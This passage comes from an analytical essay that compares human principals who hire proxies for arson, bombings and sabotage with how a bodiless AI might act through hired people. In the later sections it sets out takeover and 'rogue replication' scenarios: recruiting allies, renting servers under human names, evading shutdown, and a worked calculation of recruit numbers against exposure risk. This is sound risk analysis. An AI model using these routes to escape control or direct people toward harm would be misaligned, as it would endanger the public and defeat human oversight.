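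Bombings may now be falling too. Polisen's *Sprängningar 1 april 2025 till 31 mars 2026* lists 36 detonations in the first three months of 2026, down from about 49 in the same months of 2025, a figure implied by combining the report with the police total for January to November 2025. The bomb data centre also expected fewer explosions in 2026. If that forecast holds, the rise in bombings will have been a damaging delay in Sweden's progress, but bombings won't have permanently replaced the shootings.

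### Safe havens

Most of the measures described here catch proxies, but this often deters less than it could because prosecutors tend to charge them only with the immediate offence. In RUSI's example, someone who burns a paint factory beside a refinery and a major river may face only a minor arson charge, although the fire could have spread much further. A light sentence gives the next recruit little reason to refuse and barely affects the principal.

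Police can catch a principal only if they know who he is and the government where he is staying is willing to arrest him. They never learned who Agent 47 was. They have long known that Rawa Majid leads Foxtrot, but he moved to Tehran. A *safe haven* is a country that will not arrest or extradite someone, and it protects a principal however well investigators do their work. Ercan Findikoglu remained free until he travelled to Germany. The two men who bombed the Polish railway avoided arrest by returning to Belarus.

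Successful policing can push local gang leaders abroad, where they become remote organisers. Brå found that when police caught some gang members in the 2020s, others fled abroad and went on running their conflicts in Sweden from there. In the Swedish Police Authority's *Cross-Agency Situation Report 2025* (2025), fourteen Swedish agencies predict that their own measures will make members of criminal networks more likely to live in other countries, commit offences from there, and use foreign accounts and false identities.

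Havens do not always last. In January 2026 the Swedish police announced that Iraqi authorities had caught a senior member of Foxtrot who was suspected of ordering several murders from abroad. Cambodia arrested Chen Zhi, whose businesses had operated there for years, once protecting him had become more of a liability. A haven is most secure when the host government commissions the scheme, as Russia's intelligence services do. Other countries can then close consulates or impose sanctions, but they cannot expect an arrest.

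The table compares the measures by the step at which they act.

| Measure | Step | Before or after the harm | Best evidence | Displacement | Whom it usually reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits who refuse or report | Finding, agreeing | Before | Tesla employee's report led to an arrest | To another recruit | Nobody, or a recruiter who travels |
| Undercover officers posing as recruits | Finding, agreeing | Before | Five of seven American plots with a planner | To relatives and trusted contacts | Proxy |
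| Fake or undercover killers | Agreeing, paying | Before, if police act on the order | 32 convictions from orders on one fake site | Unknown | Principal |
| Intercepting encrypted phones | Agreeing, equipping | Both | 6,558 arrests after EncroChat | To Sky ECC, Anom and ordinary apps | Brokers and some principals |
| Closing recruiting accounts | Finding | Before, if fast enough | Little so far | To new accounts | Nobody |
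| User data from Telegram | Finding, agreeing | Mostly after | 900 American requests met in 2024 | Unknown | Proxy or broker |
| Freezing mule accounts | The act itself | During or just after | 58 percent of the money in the FBI team's cases | To new accounts and cryptocurrency | Money mule |
| Identity checks and tracing | Paying | Mostly after, but possibly before the next attack | Three saboteurs linked to one wallet | To cash, goods or no payment | Proxy, sometimes a broker |
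| Controls on commercial explosives | Equipping | Before | About 9 percent of Swedish bombings in 2025 | To fireworks and grenades | Nobody |
| Seizing weapons | Equipping | Before | 143 grenades found in Sweden in 2025 | To replacement supplies | Whoever stores them |
| Parcel and baggage screening | The act itself | Before | Replica of the Etihad bomb detected in every test | Possibly to drones | Proxy |
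| Arresting organisers | All six | Before later attacks | Six instigators in GRIMM's first six months | To safe havens | Broker or principal |
| Killing planners | Finding, agreeing, equipping | Before later attacks | Fewer Islamic State plots after 2016, as it also lost territory | To sympathisers and the Afghan branch | Planner |

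## How far could an AI without a body extend its reach?

Police could arrest an AI's recruits as easily as a gang's, and banks could freeze the accounts it paid them from. Some writers think that an AI could gain enough physical power through people to defeat humanity. Others expect institutions and the slowness of physical work to hold it back. We can test parts of both positions against the record of humans who have hired others to act for them remotely.

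### The argument that people would supply the power

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in detail in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity, setting aside whether they would want to. He assumes that an AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that there are a great many copies of it, but not that it is much cleverer than people. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He compares them to a huge number of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

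The obvious way to stop the AIs in Karnofsky's scenario is to switch off their computers, so they would need an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and build factories. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats, or a sincere promise of better treatment once AIs are in charge. The AIs would tell these allies how to make money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities would find it hard to notice anything wrong. Even a single escaped AI could begin this way, and to outsiders the operation might look like a few people renting servers for financial trading. Karnofsky calls the scenario speculative and offers it as an illustration of how an AI might avoid shutdown.

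METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, has studied how such a scenario might begin. In what it calls *rogue replication*, AI agents escape their developers' control, copy themselves onto computers that they rent or steal, and earn money to pay for more. This would fall far short of a takeover. Governments and companies could probably cut the agents off from most of the supply of advanced chips, and the agents would need other abilities or many more resources to do great damage. But an agent that paid for its own computers would be a principal, with no user who could tell it to stop.

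In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make the much stronger claim that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would beat humanity as easily as a chess program beats the best human players, even without a body. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if such an AI did not care about people and used the world's resources for its own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect, even if it hated no one. To do that, an AI would need control of a large part of the world's industry, far more than any principal has gained through hired strangers.

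Some people who do not expect a catastrophe also believe that an AI could act through humans. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a powerful AI could use an ordinary computer to give directions to humans, order materials and direct experiments. Krook adds that hired people would give an agent the use of their senses as well as their hands. For instance, an agent having food delivered could ask the courier whether the food smelled bad.

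### The reply that institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that how fast society changes will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

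They criticise what they call technological determinism, the view that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics. Those critics presumably include Yudkowsky and Soares.

The clinical trial is a weaker comparison for a hostile AI than for a drug company, because part of the delay comes from rules. An AI willing to break the law would not wait for a regulator's approval, but a shortage of skill, equipment or trustworthy helpers would slow it down, as it would anyone else. Foxtrot needed nobody's permission to send Johannes Natland to Huddersfield, but it did need two guns, a stolen car and someone to hide the guns in the woods.

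Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Managing recruits is open-ended work too, since no automatic test can establish whether a nervous teenager will get on the plane. The AI shop and café managers' muddled orders and forgotten staff rotas fit this account. But this describes AI in late 2026, and the gap could close.

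However quickly it closes, they think that making each model behave well is only part of the defence, because they expect very capable models to stay widely available. They think the most neglected part is making society more resilient. Against hired proxies, that would favour measures that work whoever gives the orders, such as parcel scanners, which detect a bomb whether a person or a program arranged the delivery.

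### Which premises can the record test?

Every principal in these cases was human or had humans behind it, so they cannot show whether AIs would want to attack anyone or would cooperate with one another. The cases are much more useful for assessing the later parts of Karnofsky's argument, which concern what people will do for someone they have never met.

The Japanese account sellers, Oleksandr Didenko's rented identities and Christina Chapman's laptop farm strongly support his claim that people would lend an AI their names and premises. Chapman's house was in effect a very small headquarters for remote actors who didn't own it. But it held only a few shelves of office laptops, and millions of AIs would need specialised hardware. A private house that drew as much electricity as a data centre would not go unnoticed for three years, as hers did.

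The evidence is weaker that a principal could combine many hired people into a large, skilled project. Ukraine's security service did this twice with unwitting drivers, but it had an intelligence agency's resources and, for Operation Spiderweb, a trusted couple inside Russia. The evidence is weakest that an AI's allies could keep property after a government had turned against them. Scam compounds lasted for years because officials or armed groups protected them, and several collapsed once that protection ended.

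None of this can refute Yudkowsky and Soares, since no human principal was a superintelligence and some were plainly careless. But the Etihad plot exposes a problem with the comparison to chess. A chess program can see the whole board, and its pieces always go where it moves them. The plot's planner couldn't see what was happening at check-in, and the man he relied on took the bomb out of the luggage and then lied about why. A much cleverer planner might have chosen someone steadier or had him wear a camera, but would still have needed someone else to put the bag on the plane. The two camps differ mainly on how far intelligence can make up for not being there, and no precedent settles that question.

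### How would an AI compare with a human principal?

An AI's greatest advantage would be having time for far more people. Phone fraudsters in Russia can spend days talking one victim into arson, which limits how many victims each of them can manage. An AI could hold thousands of these conversations at once. It could do so in any language, so it would not need an intermediary like the salsa teacher who gave Russian intelligence access to Spanish speakers. It would also research targets itself. One recruiter told a fictitious Estonian recruit to find his own fuel depot, which an AI could have located on a map.

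Hiring through software also makes it much easier to find accomplices. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that security experts have usually assumed an attacker must find them through underground forums, encrypted chats or personal contacts. The postings they studied on RentAHuman were open to anyone and covered 46 countries. However, although the site advertises physical help, workers could do almost 92 percent of the jobs remotely.

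Contacting more people also raises the risk that one of them will go to the police. Messages sent in bulk are easier to recognise, as some of the automated postings on RentAHuman were. An AI could vary its timing and wording, but then it would have to keep thousands of different stories consistent.

Nobody can imprison an AI, but many human principals also face little risk of prison because they live in Russia or Iran. Unlike them, an AI runs on computers that somebody else owns and pays people from accounts that somebody else can close. A hosting company could shut it down in minutes without a trial or an extradition request. Copies on other companies' computers would help it survive, but each would need an account and a way to pay the bill. To be as safe as Rawa Majid was in Tehran, an AI would need a government or a large company that chose to protect it.

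An AI would also have trouble enforcing its bargains, since people have little reason to fear an unknown username. It could use deposits and hired enforcers, as the Russian drug shops do. But those shops already have a reputation for punishing thieves, and an AI would have to build one while its first recruits were free to steal from it.

A large group of AI copies would also be less varied than a large group of people. Zhu and Cai found that teams of AI agents gain from specialising but cost more and tend to fail together. If an undercover officer found a story that fooled one copy of an AI handler, it would probably fool the rest, whereas a gang's recruiters make different mistakes.

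Some of these weaknesses disappear if a human criminal uses an AI as a handler. The criminal can supply the money, the accounts and perhaps a frightening reputation, while the AI talks to the people they hire. This does not require the AI to escape anyone's control, and it is likely to happen well before an AI hires criminals for its own purposes.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why hiring more people helps a principal only up to a point.

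Suppose a project has five steps that must all work, and each recruit who attempts a step succeeds half the time. With one recruit per step, the project succeeds only about 3 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03). Researchers commonly use the same 50 percent success rate to measure how long a task an AI can handle, but Zhu and Cai note that many real uses demand a higher one.

The principal can improve the odds by giving each step to *m* recruits at once, so that only one has to succeed. All *m* fail with probability 0.5^m, so the chance that every step works is (1 − 0.5^m)^5. But each recruit also has some chance, *q*, of exposing the whole project by talking, getting caught or turning out to be a police officer. The project involves 5*m* recruits, so the chance that none exposes it is (1 − q)^(5m). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the project succeeds without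 anyone exposing it.

| Recruits per step | Total recruits | All five steps work | Works and stays secret, q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 10 | 24% | 21% | 14% | 3% |
| 3 | 15 | 51% | 44% | 24% | 2% |
| 4 | 20 | 72% | 59% | 26% | 1% |
| 5 | 25 | 85% | 66% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 30 | 92% | 68% | 20% | 0.1% |

If each recruit has a 5 percent chance of exposing the project, the principal does best with four recruits per step, because any more would add more risk than help. Even then, the project fails about three times out of four. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent per recruit, the chance of success is at most about 3 percent, however many people the principal hires. An AI's ability to manage thousands of recruits would therefore help very little in such a project unless it could also keep each recruit's chance of exposing the project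 low.

The principal would do better to try recruits one at a time, stopping as soon as someone completes the step, than to hire several at once. With one recruit at a time, the probability that a step succeeds before anyone exposes the project is (1 − q)/(1 + q). If q is 5 percent, the whole project has a 61 percent chance of success and takes about ten recruits on average instead of 20. If q is 20 percent, the chance is 13 percent. This only works if a failed attempt goes unnoticed and the principal can tell that it failed. A botched fire may lead the owner to hire guards, and a recruit who wants his fee may claim that he delivered a package when he didn't.

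The formulas also assume that recruits succeed or fail independently. In reality, their failures often share a cause. If the principal's instructions have a one-in-five chance of being wrong at each step, and wrong instructions make every recruit at that step fail, the project can succeed at most about 33 percent of the time, even with unlimited recruits and perfect secrecy. In the extreme case, where all the recruits for a step succeed or fail together, using four instead of one would only add risk. At a *q* of 5 percent, the project's chance of success would drop from 26 percent to about 1 percent.

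Shared causes of exposure, by contrast, can improve the project's odds. Suppose that police find either everyone or no one, and that each recruit's risk is still 5 percent. The project then stays secret 95 percent of the time regardless of its size, and with four recruits per step its chance of success would be 69 percent. A real principal could not count on this, because whatever links the recruits usually makes each of them easier to find. A shared wallet, for example, can lead police from one saboteur to the others.

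Nobody has measured *q*. For violent crime it is probably well above 5 percent where police are looking for such plots, given how often informants and undercover agents reached the Islamic State's American recruits. It should be much lower for people who have no idea that anything is wrong. If *q* is 1 percent and each recruit succeeds 90 percent of the time, as a decent contractor would, two recruits per step are enough for an 86 percent chance of success. The principal can get both a lower *q* and more reliable recruits by making the work legal.

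### Legal companies and willing allies

A legal company could avoid most of the problems criminals have with strangers. It can advertise openly, choose people with the right skills and check their references. It can rent a warehouse without a cover story. If a supplier keeps the money and delivers nothing, the company can sue, whereas Foxtrot uses threats and guns. Its employees have no crime to report unless they work out what the company is really for. Ukraine's security service relied on this when it set up a nearly genuine haulage firm in Chelyabinsk.

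An AI cannot own such a company, because the law treats it as software, not a person. Somebody else has to sign the lease, as Andon Labs did for the shop that Luna manages. That person might be deceived about the AI's aims, or might be a willing ally of the kind Karnofsky describes. One capable ally would be more useful than many paid strangers. The Tymofeyevs could assemble drones, calm a frightened driver and decide for themselves what mattered, because they knew the plan and wanted it to succeed.

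It is hard to say how many people would knowingly help a hostile AI. Some would do it for money, and the hosts of North Korean laptops show that people who need money may avoid asking where it comes from. Others might believe in the AI's cause or grow attached to it. Jaswant Singh Chail seems to have grown attached to his chatbot companion, although that chatbot had no plan of its own. Believers accept risks that hired people would refuse, but they are not necessarily competent. The Islamic State relied on believers for its virtually planned plots, and 89 percent of those plots failed.

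An ally would also have a lot of power over the AI. The servers, the bank accounts and the factory would legally be his, and an AI that fell out with him could not sue to get them back. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might offer allies good treatment after a takeover, but a sensible ally would know he could not enforce that promise. Regular income is a better reason to stay loyal, and it probably explains why Chapman kept forwarding the wages that passed through her accounts.

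A company also has to deal with people criminals can ignore. Banks ask who owns it, and officials may want to see its permits, tax returns and premises. The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe therefore apply in full to an AI that stays within the law. Moving from crime to legal business would make an AI's projects safer and more ambitious, but it would also slow them down and leave records that name a human.

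The AI may not have to start the company. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on how AI could speed up physical production, AI could make ordinary manual workers nearly as productive as today's best, or more so, by directing their work. This requires better thinking but not better machines, so the essay places it before fully automated factories. How fast it spread would depend on regulation and on how well people adapted, and the gains would be limited by how efficiently humans can work. If businesses adopt AI managers because they are profitable, a hostile AI could end up managing a skilled workforce that it never had to recruit. Karnofsky likewise expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful. The criminal record has no example of a ready-made workforce like this, since even the most successful gangs had to find their own people.

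### Five levels of reach

The confidence levels in the table are judgements about whether an AI could achieve each of five kinds of result at least occasionally. They apply to an AI that has some money and working accounts and manages people about as well as a competent human handler, which today's agents do not yet do reliably. The last column is for an AI that also has a legal company or a capable human ally.

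| Level | Closest precedent | Binding limit | Confidence with hired strangers only | Confidence with a company or ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal errands | Jobs on RentAHuman, and Andon Labs' shop and café | Noticing when work goes wrong | Very high | Very high |
| Single crimes | The Leyton warehouse fire | A recruit who is both willing and competent | High | High |
| Dispersed campaigns | Russian sabotage in Europe, and Hydra's couriers | A steady supply of money and accounts | Moderate | Moderate to high |
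| Skilled multi-step projects | Operation Spiderweb | A capable person who knows the plan | Low | Moderate |
| Lasting control of sites or industry | Scam compounds | Protection from the state, and a large skilled workforce | Very low | Low |

**Legal errands** need little argument, because AI agents have already arranged some, though usually with human help.

**Single crimes** get a high rating only because the rating measures whether an AI could sometimes succeed. Any particular attempt would still be likely to fail. An AI could send the same kind of messages and promise the same cryptocurrency as El Money. The rating also depends on the model, because a criminal would first have to find or make an agent that, unlike Andon Labs' Vendo, did not refuse illegal orders.

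An AI may have its greatest advantage over a human principal in **dispersed campaigns**. Unlike the five-step project in the example, a campaign isn't ruined by any single failure. If 20 people each attempt a separate fire and each has a half chance of success, about ten fires will start, and arresting one arsonist need not prevent the others. That favours a principal who can manage many recruits at once. But the principal must also pay many people without linking them, and each frozen account would cut off several recruits. Russia could rely on brokers and couriers when one payment channel failed. An AI would have to hire such people too, and they could easily cheat it.

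**Skilled multi-step projects** are where the calculation above applies most directly. An AI might need fewer skilled people than a human principal if it could coach unskilled ones through difficult work. The Islamic State's planners had poor results when they coached recruits through online messages. Live video would let an AI watch a recruit's hands and correct him immediately, which could improve results substantially, but no case in the record tests this. An ally raises the rating from low to moderate because the two most impressive operations of this kind both had trusted people who understood the whole plan.

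The most alarming scenarios require **lasting control of sites or industry**. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep their own mines, factories and power plants running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and robots, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

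Cotra and Lee also discuss an earlier stage that depends on human labour, in which an AI would run everything and direct unskilled people through earpieces and head-mounted cameras. Lee accepts that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. The two disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of a task, that person has to be in Chile.

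Lee also objects that much of the knowledge that keeps industry running is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first reply seems stronger because it relies on companies doing what they are already paid to do, whereas trial and error in a chip factory takes time and ruins expensive equipment.

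Others expect a much faster change. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that superintelligent systems could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, perhaps with coached, unskilled workers as an intermediate step. Lee's favourite counterexample is a four-mile-an-hour delivery robot that seemed about to spread everywhere but still hadn't six years later. Robot delivery is a business with thin profits, so the example would be less relevant to an AI that did not need to make money. However, the AI would still need the factories, and the companies that own them would have to agree to the conversion.

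The largest workforces in the criminal record are far too small for any of this. By the UN's estimates, about 220,000 people may have been trapped in scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, which is roughly 2 percent of ten million. They worked under guard for many separate organisations, at jobs that took little training. The rating for hired strangers is very low because of that gap. The rating for companies and allies is only slightly higher, because a government that recognised the danger could seize the sites, and the employees could walk out. An AI that depended on millions of people would have to keep most of them willing to work, or at least unaware of any reason to stop.
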